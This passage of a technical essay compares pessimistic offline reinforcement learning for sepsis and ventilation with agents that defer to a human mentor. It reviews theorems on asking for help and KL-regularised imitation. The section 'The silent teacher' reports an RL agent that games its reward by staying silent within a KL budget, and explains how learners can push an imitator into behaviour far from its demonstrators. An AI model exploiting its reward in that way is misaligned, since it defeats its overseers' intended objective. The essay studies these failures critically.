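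Kaushik and colleagues give no rate of agreement for individual patients. Their evidence is a set of charts that pool all the decisions in a group, and two policies can have identical charts while treating different people. If the doctors and the policy each give a high dose in 30 percent of cases, they could still disagree in 60 percent. Kaushik and colleagues also plotted mortality against the gap between the doctor's dose and the policy's, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same shape for a random policy and for one that never treats. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and that alone produces the curve. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their policy still needs a quantitative evaluation.

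*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepVent, a policy trained with CQL to choose three ventilator settings every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation. Each setting has seven levels. The main reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. The table gives the estimated values.

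| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.502 |
| Clone of the doctors | 0.572 |
| CQL, survival reward only | 0.729 |
| CQL, with an added reward for improving vital signs | 0.743 |

Ignoring discounting, the doctors' value corresponds to about 25 percent of patients dying and the best policy's to about 13 percent. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers calculated the doctors' value from recorded outcomes but estimated the others with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's value. The clone's estimated value was 0.07 higher than that of the doctors it copied, perhaps because it left out their occasional mistakes or because the network overestimates values.

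Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need patients whose entire treatment matched the policy, but it has to extrapolate to treatments the doctors rarely gave. It estimated values above 1, the highest possible return, for the policy trained without pessimism. DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1, even for patients with extreme measurements, but this doesn't show that the 0.743 estimate is right.

DeepVent mostly chose settings within the doctors' usual ranges. It usually set the volume of air per breath between 5 and 7.5 milliliters per kilogram, within the range that trials support, while the policy without pessimism often went above 15. Kondrup and colleagues write that DeepVent adopted the standard low-pressure setting "spontaneously". However, CQL's objective directly raises the values of logged treatments. Kondrup and colleagues also trained with γ = 0.75, so for a patient ventilated for the full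 72 hours, the survival reward is discounted to less than 1 percent of its value at the first decision. With the survival reward alone, little in those early hours pulls the policy away from what doctors usually did.

Other clinical studies use conservative methods for similar reasons. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* uses CQL for patients waking from anesthesia. Gaps in the records are common. In *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024), doctors had used only 164 of the 196 possible combinations of ventilator settings.

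Sparse rewards make it even harder for outcomes to outweigh a policy's pull toward the doctors' decisions. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid dosing, adds small rewards for improvement in organ function and blood sugar, capped at 0.10 and 0.05 per step so that they don't override survival. Each reward measures the change from the previous step, so a patient who worsens and then recovers by the same amount earns almost nothing from them. This limits how much the policy can gain just by improving these measurements.

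### What agreement with doctors can mean

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) says doctors need a treatment policy whose advice is close enough to their own to seem safe, but different enough to improve care. Studies therefore often report how well a policy agrees with doctors, but this agreement is hard to interpret. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the probability that a policy gives to the doctor's action as a measure of how reasonable that action is under the policy, but this probability would be high even for a policy that only imitated the doctors.

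A pessimistic policy might agree with doctors because the outcomes show that they are right. It might also agree because the records contain too few alternatives, and then it would agree just as closely with mediocre doctors. The false-reward control from the robot experiments could help separate the two explanations. If CQL still gave high doses to the sickest patients after the survival and death labels were swapped, the outcomes would explain little of its agreement with doctors. Neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Kondrup and colleagues report such a test.

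Agreement with doctors can also come from how researchers choose and check policies. Gottesman and colleagues advise limiting studies to treatments doctors have given and to policies that resemble theirs, partly because this raises the effective sample size. They think a realistic goal is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) makes the same trade-off when a language model's policy selects a treatment, and warns that maximizing value tends to favor treatments that cannot be verified from the records. This is sensible advice for anyone who has only records, but a policy that was right to depart from the doctors' choices would have the weakest evidence in its favor, so researchers would be likely to discard it.

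To see whether a pessimistic policy has learned from outcomes, it is best to look at similar patients whom doctors often treated differently, because the records support several treatments for them and the penalties are small. But the doctors may have chosen differently because of something the records leave out.

### Signs nobody recorded

The patients' greyness in the earlier examples was a confounder, because it affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of danger that nobody writes down. A vasopressor raises survival from 40 to 60 percent in the patients with mottled skin and from 90 to 94 percent in the others. The doctor sees the skin and gives the drug to 400 of the 500 patients with mottled skin and to 50 of the other 500.

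- Of the 450 treated patients, 240 + 47 = 287 survive, or 64 percent.
- Of the 550 untreated patients, 40 + 405 = 445 survive, or 81 percent.

The drug appears to lower survival by 17 percentage points, but 77 percent of patients would actually survive if everyone received it, compared with 65 percent if nobody did. The table shows the results of applying the ward's LCB rule, with δ = 0.05, to logs of different sizes with the same proportions.

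| Patients in the log | Lower bound, drug | Lower bound, no drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| True survival if everyone got this choice | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The rule withholds the drug at every sample size. With 100 patients, the lower bound for no drug is still below the true value. With 1,000 it exceeds the true value, and more data bring it closer to the wrong number. The penalty accounts for chance variation in the records, but not for the error that comes from which patients the doctor chose to treat.

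Off-policy evaluation doesn't reveal the mistake. It would estimate 81 percent survival under the no-drug policy, compared with the doctor's actual 73 percent, with an ample effective sample size of 550. True survival under the no-drug policy would be 65 percent.

Staying close to the doctor's behavior limits the harm from confounding. A learner that gave the drug to a random 45 percent of these patients, the same share the doctor treated, would save about 70 percent of the group. That is worse than the doctor, who knows which patients need the drug, but better than the LCB rule. Methods that keep the policy near the doctor's treatment frequencies therefore give some protection against confounding that a penalty on small samples can't. They lose that protection as the analyst relaxes the constraint to make use of a larger log.

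The first question in the 2019 *guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* is whether the system has access to every variable that influenced the doctors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a recent review, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true" and notes that the record misses clinicians' overall impression of a patient. This doubt applies to the AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid. Palmer and colleagues (2019) found it difficult to tell whether less fluid would improve outcomes or is merely associated with better ones.

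Analysts can also create confounders from information the hospital did record. Jeter and colleagues note that within one four-hour window, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. A summary of that window then shows a patient with normal pressure who got the drug. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26 percent of treatments.

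In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) trained a sepsis model on 21,065 MIMIC-IV patients. It estimates the risk of death for 12 treatments from similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimate, without a pessimistic penalty. On 6,928 other patients, it matched the doctors on 67.6 percent of fluid decisions and 90.5 percent of vasopressor decisions, and its estimated value was 2.97 higher than theirs (95 percent interval 1.22 to 4.61). But it may do worse where doctors' choices vary, since its estimated value was 1.43 lower than theirs (−4.21 to 1.83) for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely.

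That interval includes zero, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. Theory predicts that a learner gains most where the data are broad. In a hospital, the breadth may come from doctors responding to signs the learner doesn't observe. Complex cases may also just be harder to predict, and the study's data can't separate the two explanations.

### Tests outside the records

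Sivaraman and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six deliberately difficult written cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time. Always following the model's recommendation would have been optimal 31.8 percent of the time, but physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant gain over unaided physicians. When the advice was poor, physicians often picked a neighboring dose, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the advice.

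No patients took part, and the standard was doctors' opinions, so a policy that had found something better than expert practice would have scored badly.

Randomized trials can test single recommendations. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that OVISS, a reinforcement learning study of when to add the drug vasopressin in septic shock, favored starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors waited until 0.37. *ABC’S of AI* calls for caution because OVISS estimated a larger reduction in deaths than randomized trials of such drugs support. The pooled relative risk in those trials is 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in 13 hospitals that compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine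 dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4. The trial can show whether earlier treatment lowers mortality on average, but it doesn't test a learned policy that picks a different moment for each patient.

Clinical records can show that a pessimistic policy stays in familiar ranges and avoids some obviously dangerous advice, but not whether patients would live longer under it or how much of its agreement with doctors comes from their skill. Answering those questions would take a trial that assigns patients to the policy's advice or to usual care, and neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Kondrup and colleagues ran one.

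## Comparison with agents that ask a mentor

An offline learner has the doctor's past decisions but cannot ask the doctor for new ones. In other work, agents learn while they act and can pass a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines such a mentor with pessimism, so its agent can ask for help where a pessimistic offline learner cannot.

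### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a weighted list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions. A world-model's predictions may depend on the whole history, so the agent doesn't assume that states ever repeat. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the world-models that predicted well.

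To plan, the agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Suppose three world-models hold nearly all the weight, and the table gives each drug's value in each model.

| World-model | Weight | Drug A | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
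| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

At β = 0.5 the agent considers only world-model 1 and gives drug C. At β = 0.8 it also considers world-model 2, where drug C is worth only 0.60, so it gives drug A. At β = 0.95 it considers all three, and drug A still has the highest worst-case value, 0.65.

This is absolute pessimism, which offline gives no general guarantee of matching the demonstrator. Here the mentor makes up for that. The agent keeps a second list, of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how she chooses, and updates it only from decisions she made at its request. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world. With Y as the worst-case value of its own plan, it asks her to choose if

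X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Z is a positive random number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. In the table, Y is 0.65 at β = 0.95. If the agent draws world-model 1 and a mentor who gives drug C, X is 0.80, and Z is less than the gap of 0.15 with probability 7.5 percent. The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better than its cautious plan. If Y = 0, every plan earns nothing in some plausible world, and the agent always asks.

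### What the mentor makes possible

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. These results depend on each other because the agent keeps asking while the mentor might do much better, and it learns from her decisions what happens when someone acts as she does. Among the world-models that keep substantial weight, predictions of those outcomes converge, so the agent's worst-case estimate of the value of acting like her approaches the true value. Once its own plan is at least that good, it has little reason to ask.

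A third theorem concerns events that have never happened. For such an event E, imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until E occurs and pays zero reward forever afterward. Until E happens, no observation can tell the twin from the truth, so their relative weights never change. If β is high enough, the agent always counts the twin among its plausible worlds, and any plan that causes E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

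1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the twin's weight divided by w. Nobody has to describe E in advance.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk to 5 percent requires a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make the first N decisions, which can greatly raise the weight of the true world. But that wouldn't change c, because the twin predicts the results of those decisions equally well. Even if w rose to 0.5, β would still have to be 0.999975.

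The theorem also covers good events. An untried drug combination could cure everyone, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably still leave it to the mentor to try first. As β approaches 1, the agent almost surely never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided the world-models can represent that restriction. This resembles support restriction, which confines an offline learner to treatments the doctor has used.

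High pessimism doesn't turn this agent into a clone of the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. For every β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. CQL and TD3+BC, by contrast, reduce to behavior cloning when their penalties dominate.

These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive amount. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance. Updating the weights and planning over them are intractable unless the list of world-models is very simple. The paper reports no experiments.

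The guarantee about value is also limited. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that earlier guarantees of this kind measure the agent's performance from the state its past errors have led to. If the agent damages a patient's kidneys in the first week, it is compared with a doctor who takes over the patient after the damage. The theorem about unprecedented events covers part of this gap, provided that nobody had caused such damage before.

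### The four tests applied

The opening section proposed four ways to tell deference from mere agreement. The table applies them to the LCB rule, to SPIBB (which copies the behavior policy wherever data are scarce), and to the agent that asks a mentor.

| Test | LCB rule | SPIBB | Mentor-asking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back on the person's choice when unsure | Often, but not for a new kind of patient | Yes, if the analyst knows her policy everywhere | Sometimes, by asking her |
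| Has a floor at her level | Approximately, for a consistent doctor | Yes, up to a stated shortfall | Yes, in the limit |
| Hands her live decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Changes when she objects | Only after retraining | Only after retraining | Only through decisions it asked her to make |

Offline pessimism does best on the first two tests. ATAC's guaranteed minimum performance, where it holds, is arguably stronger than the mentor-asking agent's because it applies from the first day of use. No offline method in the table does anything on the third test.

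The mentor-asking agent does only a little better on correction. It learns from the mentor's decisions when it asks for them, but it has no way to receive objections she raises on her own. In other systems, a mentor watches and intervenes at will. Cohen and Hutter see a risk in relying on such intervention, since a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions even if she would never carry it out herself.

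### A patient the log has never seen

Suppose a patient arrives with a blood disorder that appears nowhere in the log. As before, the LCB rule has no basis for choosing a drug, and SPIBB has one only if someone has written down the doctor's policy. An offline learner may steer the patients it treats away from unrecorded states, but it can't prevent new patients from arriving in one. Until someone retrains it, it doesn't learn from the outcome of its prescription, and it gives the next patient with the disorder the same treatment.

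The mentor-asking agent, given the same patient, has three equally weighted world-models. In each, a different drug works, with a value of 0.9, and the other two have a value of 0.2. The agent has no information about which drug the doctor would choose. Every drug has a worst case of 0.2, so Y is 0.2. One time in three, the sampled mentor-model chooses the drug that works in the sampled world-model. The gap is then 0.7, and the agent asks with probability 35 percent. Overall it asks about 12 percent of the time, and otherwise chooses more or less arbitrarily, as the LCB rule does.

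If the wrong drugs are fatal, so that the value 0.2 becomes 0, every drug has a worst case of 0 and the agent always asks. When the doctor gives drug C and the patient recovers, the two world-models that predicted death lose their weight. The agent can then treat the next such patient without asking.

The agent's rate of asking is low in the milder case because it samples the mentor and the world separately. It therefore never assumes that the doctor knows which world is real, and it learns whether a drug works only from what happens to the patient, not from her choice of drug.

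### Replacing the mentor with a copy

To save a mentor's time, one can train a model of her decisions and keep the learner close to that model. Some offline methods do this, including SPIBB with an estimated baseline. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the same idea in language models, which developers fine-tune with reinforcement learning while penalizing distance from a base model trained to predict human text.

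The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, KL(π‖β), where β now stands for a base policy. It is the average of ln(π(a)/β(a)), in nats, over actions chosen by π. For a sequence of actions, the divergences of the individual steps add up. The KL divergence measures how much evidence the actions give that π chose them and not β.

A policy can be close to a clone of a person and still be far from the person. Suppose a doctor never gives drug D and her clone gives it to one patient in 200. Then KL(doctor‖clone) is only 0.005. A policy identical to the clone has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖doctor) is infinite because the policy sometimes gives a drug that the doctor never gives. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to show that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a route through a third point can't be shorter than the direct one.

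A learner that favors drug D can also make it much more common. Giving it to one patient with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 200, or 5.3 nats. If the clone treats each patient separately, the penalty for ten patients is 53 nats. But if the clone predicts from the whole history, then after a few uses of drug D it may assign a high probability to this doctor giving it again, and each further use then adds little to the penalty.

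The paper's main theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues nearly maximal reward. The twin's program is only slightly longer, and it fits all past data equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. A learner can then follow the twin's policy after the event, for any length of time, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

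Nearly the same construction protects the earlier agent. That agent plans for the worst plausible world, so a twin with a tiny weight is enough to rule out an action. The imitator averages over its hypotheses, so such a twin is enough to make an action possible.

More demonstrations hardly help. They rule out events that have already occurred, but simple events keep occurring for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

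### The silent teacher

Their experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, both as the base policy and to play a student. The agent played the student's teacher, and its reward was a separate model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens (the word fragments such models produce), with a fixed total budget of KL divergence from the base model.

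With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that took few more nats. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less reliably. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time.

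A budget of 10 nats allows behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers a worried student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the base model of them. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence did not become rarer at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20.

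This is evidence for one part of the theory, that a learner can push an imitator into simple behavior that the people it imitates rarely show. There were only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one as poorly trained. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the researchers say their systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

How well the argument applies to the offline methods depends on how they model the doctor. A clone based on simple frequencies gives zero probability to a drug that she never used for a known kind of patient, so the learner cannot amplify that probability. For a new kind of patient, SPIBB's estimated baseline does not constrain the learner.

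A copy also loses whatever the doctor sees but nobody records, such as her patients' color in the earlier example. An agent that calls her to the bedside benefits from what she sees in that patient, but it still lacks such information when it later treats patients itself.

### A copy that leaves room for questions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts that the doctor gives drug A to 90 percent of these patients and drug C to 10 percent, and another predicts 60 and 40. The imitator gives drug A with probability 0.6 and drug C with probability 0.1, and it asks the doctor with the remaining probability of 0.3.

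As the models come to agree, the probability of asking shrinks. The researchers prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time, and that with high probability the true demonstrator stays among the plausible models. This requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the models from the start. It also requires a well-chosen threshold for what counts as plausible, and the researchers can offer no general guidance on how to choose it.

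In a test, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of an invented travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. It started with about half a million possible demonstrators and asked the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Only three eighths of the steps involve a request, so it asked on about 4 percent of requests. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because with the threshold used, its bound on the sum of cubed probabilities exceeds 10⁴⁴ whatever the prior weights, and that sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length.

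Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the base policy for reinforcement learning. If the demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than hers, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of her. In the ward, if one plausible model gives drug D to one patient in 200 and another never gives it, the imitator's probability of giving it is zero, and no policy within a finite budget can give it. Sometimes no policy stays within the budget, and then the learner has to ask for help or refrain from acting. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator at the scale of a language model, so the proposal has no experimental support. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible.

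### Learning from a log when to call the doctor

Asking for help doesn't require an agent that learns from scratch. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* uses a log to decide when a finished policy should hand over. A hospital receives a policy trained elsewhere and has a log of its own doctors' decisions. From the log, the method estimates many plausible versions of how patients respond, and at each step it compares letting the policy act now with letting the doctor act now. Both options allow for handovers later. The doctor takes over if

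P( value with the policy now < value with the doctor now − c ) > τ,

where c is the cost of her time and τ is a threshold.

The table gives the average value for the policy alone, the expert alone and the two combined, with c left out.

| Task | Policy | Expert | Combined | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
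| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, subtype M | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination has the highest value in every row, although in the third its lead over the expert is within the margin of error. A learned policy stands in for the diabetes clinician, and treatment rules from guidelines or clinical collaborators stand in for the HIV experts. The HIV values also come from records of other people's decisions, which are difficult to use for judging a policy.

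In the synthetic problem, the method handed over control several steps before the bad state, when rewards were still good but the policy's choices raised the later risk. A version that used only immediate rewards handed over only once it was already in the bad state.

This method compares expected results, so it doesn't automatically ask about unfamiliar cases. Suppose the doctor and the policy would give different drugs to the patient with the unrecorded blood disorder. With no data, the method uses the same prior for both drugs, so the probability that the doctor's is better by more than c is below one half. A hospital that sets τ at 0.5 would never call her for such a patient, but one that sets it at 0.1 probably would. The policy is also fixed, so it doesn't learn from her decisions. The paper warns that deferring to a biased expert passes on the bias.

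*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* reports on another system, which learns from records of antibiotic prescriptions. The system came to act on the cases where doctors did worst and leave the others to them. When it deferred on more than 40 percent of cases, its lead over doctors on the remaining ones widened. It decides whether to defer on each case based on how well doctors do, which the LCB rule never assesses.

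### Asking whenever a case is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor about every unfamiliar case. It predicts what she would do and acts on the prediction only if she once chose the same action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise she decides, and the agent stores the case. A single answer therefore immediately affects decisions about similar patients, unlike a record added to an offline learner's log.

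The paper motivates the mentor with a problem that no learner can solve alone. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which beforehand, so trying either one risks low reward forever. The learner can find out which to take by asking a competent mentor once, or from a log that records her choice, which is why an offline learner can also be safe here.

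The researchers prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward per step, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero. Both start from the same state, so early disasters count against the agent. The rate at which it asks also tends to zero. The bounds on the total shortfall and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, that allows about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and 534,000 when n is 10, so with ten measurements per patient, the doctor might still make half the decisions.

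The proof assumes that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The agent ignores rewards, so it has no way to improve on the mentor. An offline pessimist has rewards but no mentor, so the two approaches might complement each other. Plaut and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving the agent an initial offline dataset so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

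In a 2019 result by Kosoy, an agent with a finite set of hypotheses eventually surpasses a mediocre mentor. This requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to choose the best one at least occasionally. A support-restricted offline learner depends on the doctor in much the same way, because it considers only treatments the doctor has sometimes chosen.

### Whether the word "deference" fits

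The best argument for calling pessimism deference is that a log consists of the mentor's answers, collected in advance. The first ward's log has 415 of them for one kind of patient, and asking again would add one more. The mentor-asking agent can begin with a long run of mentor-led decisions, and an offline learner is like such an agent that can no longer ask. The doctor's influence on a pessimistic learner fades as data accumulate, but the mentor-asking agent also stops asking, so this doesn't count against calling pessimism deference. Both will depart from the doctor's choices when the evidence for something better is strong enough.

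The main objection is that a pessimistic learner avoids uncertainty without assessing the doctor. The LCB rule uses only counts and outcomes, so it would prescribe the same drug if a random number generator had assigned the treatments in the first ward and produced the same 415 records. A rule that would follow random assignments just as readily isn't deferring to the doctor. Its inputs don't include whether she is an expert or a student. The experiments with false rewards suggest the same thing, since learners there often stayed inside the data because of the rule that ended each recording, which need not reflect the demonstrator's judgment.

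One reply is that only behavior matters. A patient who gets the doctor's usual drug is no worse off if the program doesn't evaluate the doctor. The agents that ask a mentor support this reply because they assume so little about her. Cohen and Hutter's agent estimates how well the mentor would do, but whatever the estimate, it asks her when every plan might earn nothing, and it never assumes that she has information it lacks. The agent of Plaut and colleagues keeps no estimate of her skill. If deference required a belief in someone's authority, neither agent would clearly qualify.

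But behavior includes what an agent would do in situations that haven't arisen. Two learners can agree on every patient in the log but treat the patient with the blood disorder differently, or respond differently when the doctor says no. By this standard, the LCB rule defers only where it has records. SPIBB has a stronger claim to deference when the analyst can evaluate the doctor's policy in any state, although it defers to a table of probabilities rather than to a doctor who can examine the patient.

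Another reply is that the analyst defers to the doctor, even if the program doesn't. In the earlier example with 999 patients on one drug and one on the other, pessimism beat the alternatives only when the doctor was probably good. An analyst who chooses a pessimistic rule for that reason has a view about the doctor's skill, and the program implements that view without representing it. The reply is weaker when the analyst chooses pessimism by habit or doesn't know who produced the data.
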